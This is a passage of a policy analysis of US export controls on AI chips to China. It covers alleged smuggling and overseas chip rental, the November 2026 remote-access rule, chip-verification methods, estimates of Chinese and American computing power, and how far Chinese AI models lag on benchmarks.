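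The documents are better evidence about prices than about Moonshot. A bank accepted the servers as security, so they probably exist. But the bank also accepted the rental contract as security, and a borrower who wants a larger loan has a reason to overstate the rent or the quality of the tenant. Even if every detail is correct, 256 chips are far too few to train a leading model.

The White House has also made a broader allegation against Moonshot. In July 2026 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote on social media that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The alleged acquisition, if true, points to a breach of the export rules. The alleged use in Thailand would be remote access, and whether that was legal then depended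 mostly on who owned the chips.

A price premium shows that chips are scarce, but not how many get through. The price could be high because few chips get through, or because many do but demand is enormous. The premium also pays middlemen for legal risk, so some of it would remain even if chips were plentiful. Its effect on the buyer is easier to measure, since a company that pays 4.5 times the American rate gets 22 percent as much computing power for the same budget.

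### Megaspeed's chips

The Megaspeed case involves both chip rental abroad and suspected smuggling. The company bought Nvidia servers, installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia, and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. From 2023 to November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. The rental business was generally lawful, but US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which would be unlawful.

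The US Commerce Department began investigating in late 2024. In May 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed that June.

In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company's chips at the US government's request. According to Grunewald, it failed to find about 50,000 of the 136,000. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a slightly different account from Bloomberg, in which Nvidia gave officials a count of chips sold through its hardware partners that was 50,000 too low. The difference matters because an incomplete sales count could reflect poor records, while chips missing from a data centre must have gone somewhere else.

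Nvidia then checked more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Huang later said Nvidia had counted every one. Nvidia has not said how many it found in those warehouses. It told Washington it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this to Bloomberg.

Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since let it send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but these seem unlikely to account for $787 million of imports. Server makers and resellers also sell Nvidia's chips, so the ban may not have reached every supplier.

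Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found no evidence of violations. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

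The case became a political scandal that month, when Huang admitted an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims, and the affair has no bearing on where the chips are. Huang said in written testimony (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that he had never given the executive confidential information and had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

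Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Department of Justice is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. The department has charged no one, and one of its officials told Newsweek that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed for suspected fraud, and Malaysia's trade ministry is checking whether any chips left the country lawfully, according to Malaysiakini's *Miti* (2026).

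The first audit is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, and Nvidia's later statement is only moderate evidence against it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer and hasn't published the count. The law firm's census may be more thorough, but Megaspeed is paying for it. An auditor independent of both companies would settle most of the question by matching serial numbers to working chips.

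### Why renting was generally legal

US export law governs the movement of goods, software and technical know-how. When a Chinese engineer rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays there, and the engineer sends it a program and data and gets the results back. The licence rules did cover shipping the chip to Malaysia, but they depended on which company received it. According to Grunewald, renting was generally legal as long as neither the chip's owner nor the owner's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

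This made legal ownership very important. Alibaba needed a licence to buy restricted chips for a Malaysian subsidiary, but it could rent the same chips from Megaspeed without one. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took Megaspeed's Malaysian business as security, so Grunewald remarks that it looked almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

Members of Congress had for some time called remote access to chips abroad a loophole. The House had passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler to extend the controls to such access, but the Senate had not. In early November 2026, Moonshot was still seeking Nvidia capacity from small European cloud companies, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). No American rule stopped those companies from selling it.

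ServerNews, a Russian technology site, cites South China Morning Post figures that put the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly more than Huawei's estimated output for the year. The same forecast, made before the November rule, was for 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It covers foreign data centres worldwide, including those in Southeast Asia, where the best-documented capacity is Megaspeed's 136,000 chips.

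Rented chips are in some respects less useful to a Chinese company than chips it owns. The provider can end the contract, the company's data leave China, and the US government can change the rules while the chips are still under its jurisdiction. A company with smuggled chips in a Chinese data centre can keep using them until they break.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule closes part of the gap by regulating the chips' purpose as well as their destination. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to bring the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

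Morrison Foerster explains that "significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million, added up over the chips in one data centre or several that operate as a unit. That is roughly 760 H200s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or about 220 B300s (28 servers), at about 54,000 each. The threshold exempts small customers but covers any data centre large enough to train a leading model.

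The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use after the chips arrive, so an owner who buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company may need a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters mainly to operators who want to buy newer American chips.

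Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. BIS considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). This requirement targets smuggling as much as renting. In the Los Angeles case, falsely naming Malaysia as the destination worked because exports there needed no licence.

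The rule requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions contestable, particularly those about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS's interpretation holds, some renting that the industry treated as lawful may have been unlawful. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

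The first reported effect came within days, when Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. One cancelled contract is little evidence of the rule's total effect, since other customers may obtain licences, spread their work over many unconnected sites, or wait to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule. Spreading work out would hamper training, which needs thousands of closely linked chips, more than it would hamper answering users' questions. The rule may also send some demand back to smugglers, because companies that can no longer rent chips have more reason to pay smugglers' prices.

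### Checking where chips are and who uses them

Both leaks depend on what sellers and officials can find out after a chip leaves the factory. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and distributors, which resell them. Under current law, Nvidia is liable for a later buyer's actions only if it has "knowledge" that the buyer intends to divert the chips, though it must ask questions when it sees warning signs. Huang's testimony closely fits that standard. He told senators that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them, which could be true even if many chips were diverted further down the chain.

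*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that could be in place within about a year. The table lists seven with their ratings.

| Method | What it checks | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Paper trail of a sample of chips | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers in the building | High | Expensive, and hosts can stage it |
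| Remote video inspection | The same, by camera | Medium | Staged or artificial video |
| Random return requests | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip | High | Not yet in use |
| Response-delay location checks | Distance from a trusted server | High | Can't see chips in transit or storage |
| Closer customer checks | Who owns the buyer | Medium | Works only before the sale |
| Audits of cloud capacity | How much computing power each customer gets | Medium | Not yet in use |

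The Super Micro indictment shows how inspections can be deceived. Prosecutors allege that in August 2025 the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers that were non-working dummies, standing in for equipment already in China. They also allege that before a Commerce Department inspection that December, the broker and others swapped serial-number stickers, and that he then posed as a lawyer's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify the identity of everyone present and test whether the machines run. Dummies would be harder to pass off if a randomly chosen chip had to be returned at short notice.

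Response-delay checks use the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than 100 kilometres away. If a trusted server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its answer with a key that only it holds, so another computer can't reply in its place.

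A slow response proves much less, because network congestion also causes delay. A chip that is switched off doesn't respond at all, which is a serious limit in a case like Megaspeed's, where Nvidia says it found the missing hardware in warehouses. The check would still have identified the 50,000 chips that investigators needed to look for. Nvidia now has a system called Fleet Intelligence that helps it verify the identity and location of chips, but Huang told the Senate that not every customer or country would accept it.

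Location checks do not prevent chips from being rented to restricted customers, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Preventing this requires knowing who the customer is. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 technical methods for monitoring chips and points out that a customer refused by one cloud company can split the work among several others. Cloud companies can already recognise AI training from a chip's power use and network traffic. Software did this with 95 percent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work.

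Chips that measure and report their own use would make deception harder. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough to be in use. Until then, the November rule depends mainly on sellers and landlords checking who owns their customers, which Avellar and Grunewald rate as moderately effective.

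Simple checks might still catch a good deal of smuggling. Grunewald observes that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company ordered far more AI chips than it had any clear use for, and received them. It would be easy to question orders from an estate agency in Florida or a drone distributor in Beijing. But the first seller often doesn't see these buyers, because they buy from a reseller several steps down the chain. BIS has a limited budget for looking further, even if Congress grants the $450 million that the administration has requested for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the work, but no such system exists yet.

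## How much computing power China has, and from which sources

How much smuggling and renting weaken the controls depends on how much computing power China has in total. No government or company publishes that figure, so researchers estimate it from sales, production estimates and investigations. Their estimates, extended to the end of 2026, add up to about 4.7 million H100-equivalents for China, compared with roughly 36 million for the United States. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's total.

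### Counting different chips in one unit

Many of these figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, which measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second divided by the number for an H100. An H20 performs about 15 percent as many operations as an H100, so the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese companies bought count as about 224,000 H100-equivalents. A B200 counts as about 2.5, so 100,000 B200s count for more than all of those H20s.

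The chip count is based mainly on company revenue. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, so a chip can enter the count months before a data centre switches it on. The count excludes Nvidia's unsold stock.

Few estimates of computing power subtract chips that have failed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the most detailed public count for China, does not. If 5 percent of chips failed each year, 14 percent of a batch bought three years ago would have failed by now.

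Double counting is a bigger risk. Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so anyone who adds that chip to China's total should subtract it from the owner's country. The 50,000 Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find in its first audit should be counted as either rented or smuggled, not both. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling once from chips that left legitimate channels and once from sales inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should appear in both estimates, so the paper averages them instead of adding them.

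### China's total by source

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its count mostly runs to the end of 2025.

Legal purchases of foreign chips account for about 460,000 of these. The H800, the H20 and similar chips designed to stay within the American limits provided about 86 percent of that computing power.

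Chinese designers sold another 900,000 AI chips, of which Huawei supplied 700,000. Alibaba's chip unit, Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's chip unit and several smaller firms sold the rest.

ChinaTalk puts smuggled chips at 452,000, while Epoch AI estimates 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s. That seems reasonable, since the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases both involved many of these newer chips.

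ChinaTalk estimates the number of rented chips at about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known and suspected data centres, many of them in Southeast Asia, and allowed for undiscovered ones.

Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026, though at the start of the year they looked likely to be China's largest source of new computing power in 2026. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table is based on three assumptions: the other Chinese designers grew as fast as Huawei, smuggling continued at its 2025 level, which Epoch AI estimates at 480,000 H100-equivalents, and rented capacity did not change.

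| Source, in thousands of H100-equivalents | End of 2025 | Added in 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Huawei | 700 | 880 | 1,580 |
| Other Chinese designers | 200 | 250 | 450 |
| Smuggled chips | 660 | 480 | 1,140 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,030 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Total | 3,050 | 1,650 | 4,700 |

Smuggled and rented chips make up 46 percent of the final total, which fits Grunewald's "almost half". This provides less confirmation than agreement between independent estimates would, because these researchers use one another's work. Epoch AI's smuggling model, for example, draws on an earlier model that Grunewald helped write.

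Much of Huawei's share also depended on a breach of the controls. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei sold about 600,000 single-die 910Bs and 650,000 two-die 910Cs, which together needed 1.9 million dies. It had obtained more than 2.9 million from TSMC, so in principle every Ascend sold by the end of 2025 could contain dies made in Taiwan. McGuire also raises this possibility in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If they all did, about 61 percent of China's computing power at the end of 2026 would come from smuggling, renting or illegal manufacture abroad. The true share is probably lower, since SMIC was also making Ascend dies.

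Two rough checks support the size of the total. A second ChinaTalk writer instead estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He described his method as less precise, so the match is partly luck. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that gave the country's AI capacity as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.) If the speaker meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and if he meant 8-bit ones, about half as many. The table gives 1.4 million for chips inside China, excluding smuggled ones, which an official count might well leave out.

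### The American total and the ratio over time

Published comparisons of the two countries differ widely because they measure different things.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest cloud companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 |
| Destination of AI chips since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | 7 |

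The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses public data on about 500 systems. It estimates that these systems hold only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the shares depend heavily on which owners announce their machines. The ownership shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and understate China's computing power because they leave out smuggled and rented chips. The third comparison, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and adds the chips that China makes itself.

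The ratios of 5, 14 and 7 therefore don't form a trend, which would require the same method at two dates. A rough comparison of that kind is possible. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, the total would also grow about 2.5-fold in 2026, to about 50 million. That implies adding 30 million during the year, which is plausible because Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports 2 million from Google's own processors in the third quarter.

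If 72 percent of the total is in the United States, the American stock rises from 14.4 million to 36 million by the end of 2026, while China's rises from 3.05 million to 4.7 million. The American stock therefore grows from 4.7 to 7.7 times China's, or from about 7 to about 10 times if the chips that Chinese companies rent are left out of China's total. Some of those rented chips are in American data centres and so are counted on both sides. Even if all of them were, counting them only for China would still leave the American stock 7.4 times as large at the end of 2026.

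In December 2025, McGuire forecast for the Council on Foreign Relations that the gap between Huawei and Nvidia would grow. His main case was that Huawei would make 400,000 AI chips in 2025, and his high case, which he considered very aggressive, was 800,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made about 800,000. Huawei then fell short of his high case for 2026, with 1.5 million chips instead of 2 million. His forecast of a growing gap has held up better than his main case, because Huawei's output is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

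Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

### How many H200s were expected and how many arrived

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026, measured in 8-bit operations. If American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic, the lead would be 49 times, because the B300 performs three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones. An earlier IFP study that used total processing performance put the lead at 31 times. The three estimates cover much the same chips and differ mostly because they use different units.

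The 49 is probably too high for 2026. IFP assumed that Huawei's chips could not compute with 4-bit numbers, but the Ascend 950 can.

IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the American lead over China to between 1.3 and 4.0 times in 8-bit operations, or between 2.1 and 6.7 times with full use of 4-bit arithmetic. Its summary gives 1.2 as the lowest figure. The lowest estimates assume that China places very large orders, helped by state subsidies, and that chip factories make H200s for China instead of newer chips for American buyers.

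McGuire considered sales of 3 million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He calculated that the 2026 sales alone would give China more computing power that year than it could make on its own in a year until 2028 or 2029.

The next table shows how several quantities of H200s would change the additions estimated above, which are 21.6 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.61 million for China before any H200s. An H200 counts as one H100.

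| H200s reaching China in 2026 | Where the number comes from | American additions as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | IFP's starting case | 19 |
| 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate of arrivals | 13 |
| 640,000 | Arrivals plus the stock held in Hong Kong | 10 |
| 1 million | IFP's highest estimate of what the rules allow | 8 |
| 2 million | Chinese orders reported in January 2026 | 6 |
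| 3 million | McGuire's scenario | 5 |

The starting case gives 19 times, close to IFP's 21, although IFP made its forecast a year earlier and with different data.

The table leaves out the B200s that could be delayed by making more H200s. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (March 2026) calculated that 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s, because the two chips use the same type of HBM. American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. If that applied to every chip in McGuire's scenario, the multiple would fall from 4.7 to 3.6. Even with this loss included, China would need about 6.5 million H200s to bring the multiple down to 1.3, the most extreme 8-bit result in IFP's detailed estimates. That is about three times the number Chinese companies had ordered and more than 160 times the number that seems to have arrived.

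Grunewald's figure of 40,000 licensed chips reaching mainland China may be too low. Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, equivalent to about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the price IFP reports for Chinese orders. Chips that got only as far as Hong Kong may explain the difference. By either count, Megaspeed alone bought more Nvidia chips than mainland China received under the new licences.

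The shortfall came mainly from Beijing's limits on imports, which the forecasts had not expected. IFP assumed that Chinese companies would want large numbers of H200s and that Beijing would let them buy the chips. McGuire thought China was refusing the weaker H20 only to get better chips, but China did not change course after Washington offered the H200. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp in the Chinese debate, which argues that the country should get the best processors it can to speed up its AI work. So far that camp has lost the argument over large-scale imports.

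### Closing or doubling each source

Without smuggled chips, China would have 4.7 − 1.14 = 3.56 million H100-equivalents, and the United States would have 36 ÷ 3.56 = 10.1 times as much computing power. With twice as many smuggled chips, China would have 5.84 million, and the United States would have 6.2 times as much.

| Source | American lead without it | American lead if it doubled |
|---|---|---|
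| Foreign chips bought legally | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Chinese designs, wherever made | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Smuggled chips | 10.1 | 6.2 |
| Chips rented abroad | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Smuggled and rented chips together | 14.2 | 5.2 |

The United States has an estimated 7.7 times as much computing power as China, so no single change in the table would bring China near parity. Ending both smuggling and renting would increase the American lead to 14.2 times. China would lose about as much computing power as it would if it had no chips of its own design.

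These figures are calculated as if each source had never existed, but smuggled chips stay in China after the smuggling stops. If enforcement had ended all smuggling on 1 January 2026, China would have lost only the 480,000 H100-equivalents assumed for that year, and the lead would be 8.5 times. Owners of rented chips can end the contracts, so a fully effective rental ban could remove the whole million at once. The November 2026 rule could therefore reduce China's computing power more than a similar improvement in enforcement against smuggling, although for now the only penalty it sets for companies already renting out chips is restrictions on their future purchases.

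The sources can also substitute for one another. If Chinese companies replaced half of their lost rental capacity with smuggled chips, the lead would rise to 8.6 times instead of 9.8 times.

### How wrong the totals could be

The largest unknown is how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about 4 percent of the 16 million that American cloud companies hold. The American lead would be 8.3 times at the lower figure and less than 3 times at the higher one. The higher figure seems implausible, because Chinese companies would be renting more than half of the capacity that also supplies nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power. But the cloud companies don't disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers, and none of the four major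 American providers would tell ChinaTalk.

The uncertainty about smuggling matters less for the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled by the end of 2025 is very wide, but the ratio falls only from 8.3 with the lowest estimate to 6.4 with the highest.

Secrecy also affects the figures for Chinese factories and data centres. In a note on AI investment, the Federal Reserve (2026) treated its Chinese data as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned data centres because it had too little information. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* puts Huawei's 2026 capacity at 750,000 chips, half of Epoch AI's estimate. If the lower figure is right and the mix of chips is the same, the American lead would be 8.5-fold.

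Peak operations per second are also an imperfect measure of what a chip can do. By that measure, Huawei's 910C has 77 percent of an H100's performance, but according to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60 percent as well. Reducing the figures for all Chinese-designed chips in the same proportion would raise the American lead to 8.5 times.

Accounting for memory speed narrows the American lead. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for running trained models, although it counts as only 15 percent of an H100 by calculation speed. If each H20 counted as a full H100, China's total would rise by almost 1.3 million H100 equivalents, and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall to 6 to 1. The American total would change much less, because a B300's advantage over an H100 is about the same in memory speed as in calculation speed.

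The United States probably has an advantage in the links between chips. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index combines calculation, memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference presumably came from the newest chips, which China can't legally import, so China's share of this capacity is probably shrinking faster than its share of H100-equivalents.

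The totals also don't show how many chips one developer can use together. Smuggled chips may be hard to keep running in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them. Signal delay seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from training large models on chips rented abroad, because training depends mainly on fast links among the chips in one data centre. ChinaTalk doubts they can do so because of the delay, but a reader who replied to its article thought Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were a likelier obstacle.

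Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is the best evidence on how concentrated computing power is inside China. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In McGuire's scenario, four Chinese companies would have split 3 million H200s equally. Each company's 750,000 chips would have been enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest one operating in December 2025.

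## Whether less computing power has meant weaker AI models

The best Chinese models are behind the best American ones on nearly every independent measure, but usually by only three to eight months. The gap would be much larger if computing power largely decided how good a model is, because the estimated ratio of American to Chinese computing power rose from 4.7 to 7.7 during 2026.

### How researchers turn test scores into months

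Researchers combine an AI model's results on many tests into one score. Because the score has no natural unit, they find the first American model that scored at least as high and count the days between the two releases.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 then led the index with 368.

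The commentator scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that two models rarely score exactly the same. Measuring a Chinese model's lag from the release of the first better American model, as Raschka does, gives the shortest estimate, and measuring from the last worse one gives the longest. A trend line through many releases avoids this choice but smooths over sudden jumps.

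Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. For 2026, it compared open-weight models with closed ones instead and found that the open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index.

Those last two figures look inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes almost seven months. The figures probably differ because American scores rise in jumps. If a new American model beats the old leader by 8 points, an open model that had just matched the old leader is now 8 points behind, but its lag in time is only a day. A lag in months can therefore look smallest just after a large American advance.

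Progress sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the best models now gain the same number of points in roughly half the time. Chinese models' lag in months could therefore halve even if the gap in ability stayed the same.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek had published, it looked only two months behind. The Commerce Department also runs the export controls, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

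CAISI assumes that a model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. It then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. On its published scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek solves one time in five, GPT-5.5 would succeed about three times in four.

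The gap was much wider on some tests with unpublished questions. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek 44 percent. On a public set of science questions, they scored 96 and 90 percent. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble public tests, so the private results are probably a better guide to the gap.

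Two further estimates use narrower tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

| Source | Models behind the American or closed frontier | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
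| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| scaling01, July 2026, on Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July 2026, on Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 4.4 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

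The shortest lags come from Artificial Analysis's indexes. According to scaling01, 58 percent of the weight in the index used for Kimi K3 goes to short coding problems and tasks done with software tools. Chinese developers have concentrated on these skills. Epoch AI's index adjusts for the difficulty of each test and includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 did worse than an American model seven months older.

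Whether the lag is shrinking also depends on the index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took about half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, shows the lag on Artificial Analysis's index falling from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the trends that scaling01 fitted in July 2026 continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on that index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

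Cybersecurity matters especially because the controls have a military purpose. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American government test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent.

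Two months later an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build such attacks about as well as Anthropic's April model, Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this in a joint report with the House select committee on China, and concludes that people can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is only slightly shorter than six months, so the evidence is stronger that a six-month lead offers little safety than that the lead has vanished.

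### What the compute gap predicts

Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for better algorithms. A method that gets the same result with half the chips counts as a doubling. If the leading developers' effective compute grows g-fold a year, a developer with R times less has what the leaders had t years ago, where g^t = R. Solving for t gives

lag in years = ln R / ln g

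If g is 10, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' effective compute is a year behind, and one with half is 3.6 months behind. Mozilla uses the same arithmetic to estimate how far open models lag closed ones. The length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and they manage tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do, so the lag is 4.4 months.

Epoch AI's table of models allows a rough estimate of g. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with perhaps 5 × 10²⁶. That is a 24-fold increase in 2.3 years, or about 3.9-fold a year.

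The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 used about a sixth as many training operations as GPT-4 had two years earlier, yet scored higher on Epoch AI's index (136.5 against 125.8). Algorithmic progress therefore reduced the computing power needed to match GPT-4 at least 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives a g of about 10.

This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI labels its figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the GPT-5 figure is only about three times GPT-4's. Measuring growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 instead would reduce g to about 4. DeepSeek V3 did much better than GPT-4, so the algorithm figure is a minimum and g could also be 20.

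| Ratio R | What it compares | Lag if g = 4 | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | American and Chinese chips, end of 2025 | 13 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 7.7 | American and Chinese chips, end of 2026 | 18 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 16 | Training of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 24 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 119 | Training of Grok 4 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 41 months | 25 months | 19 months |

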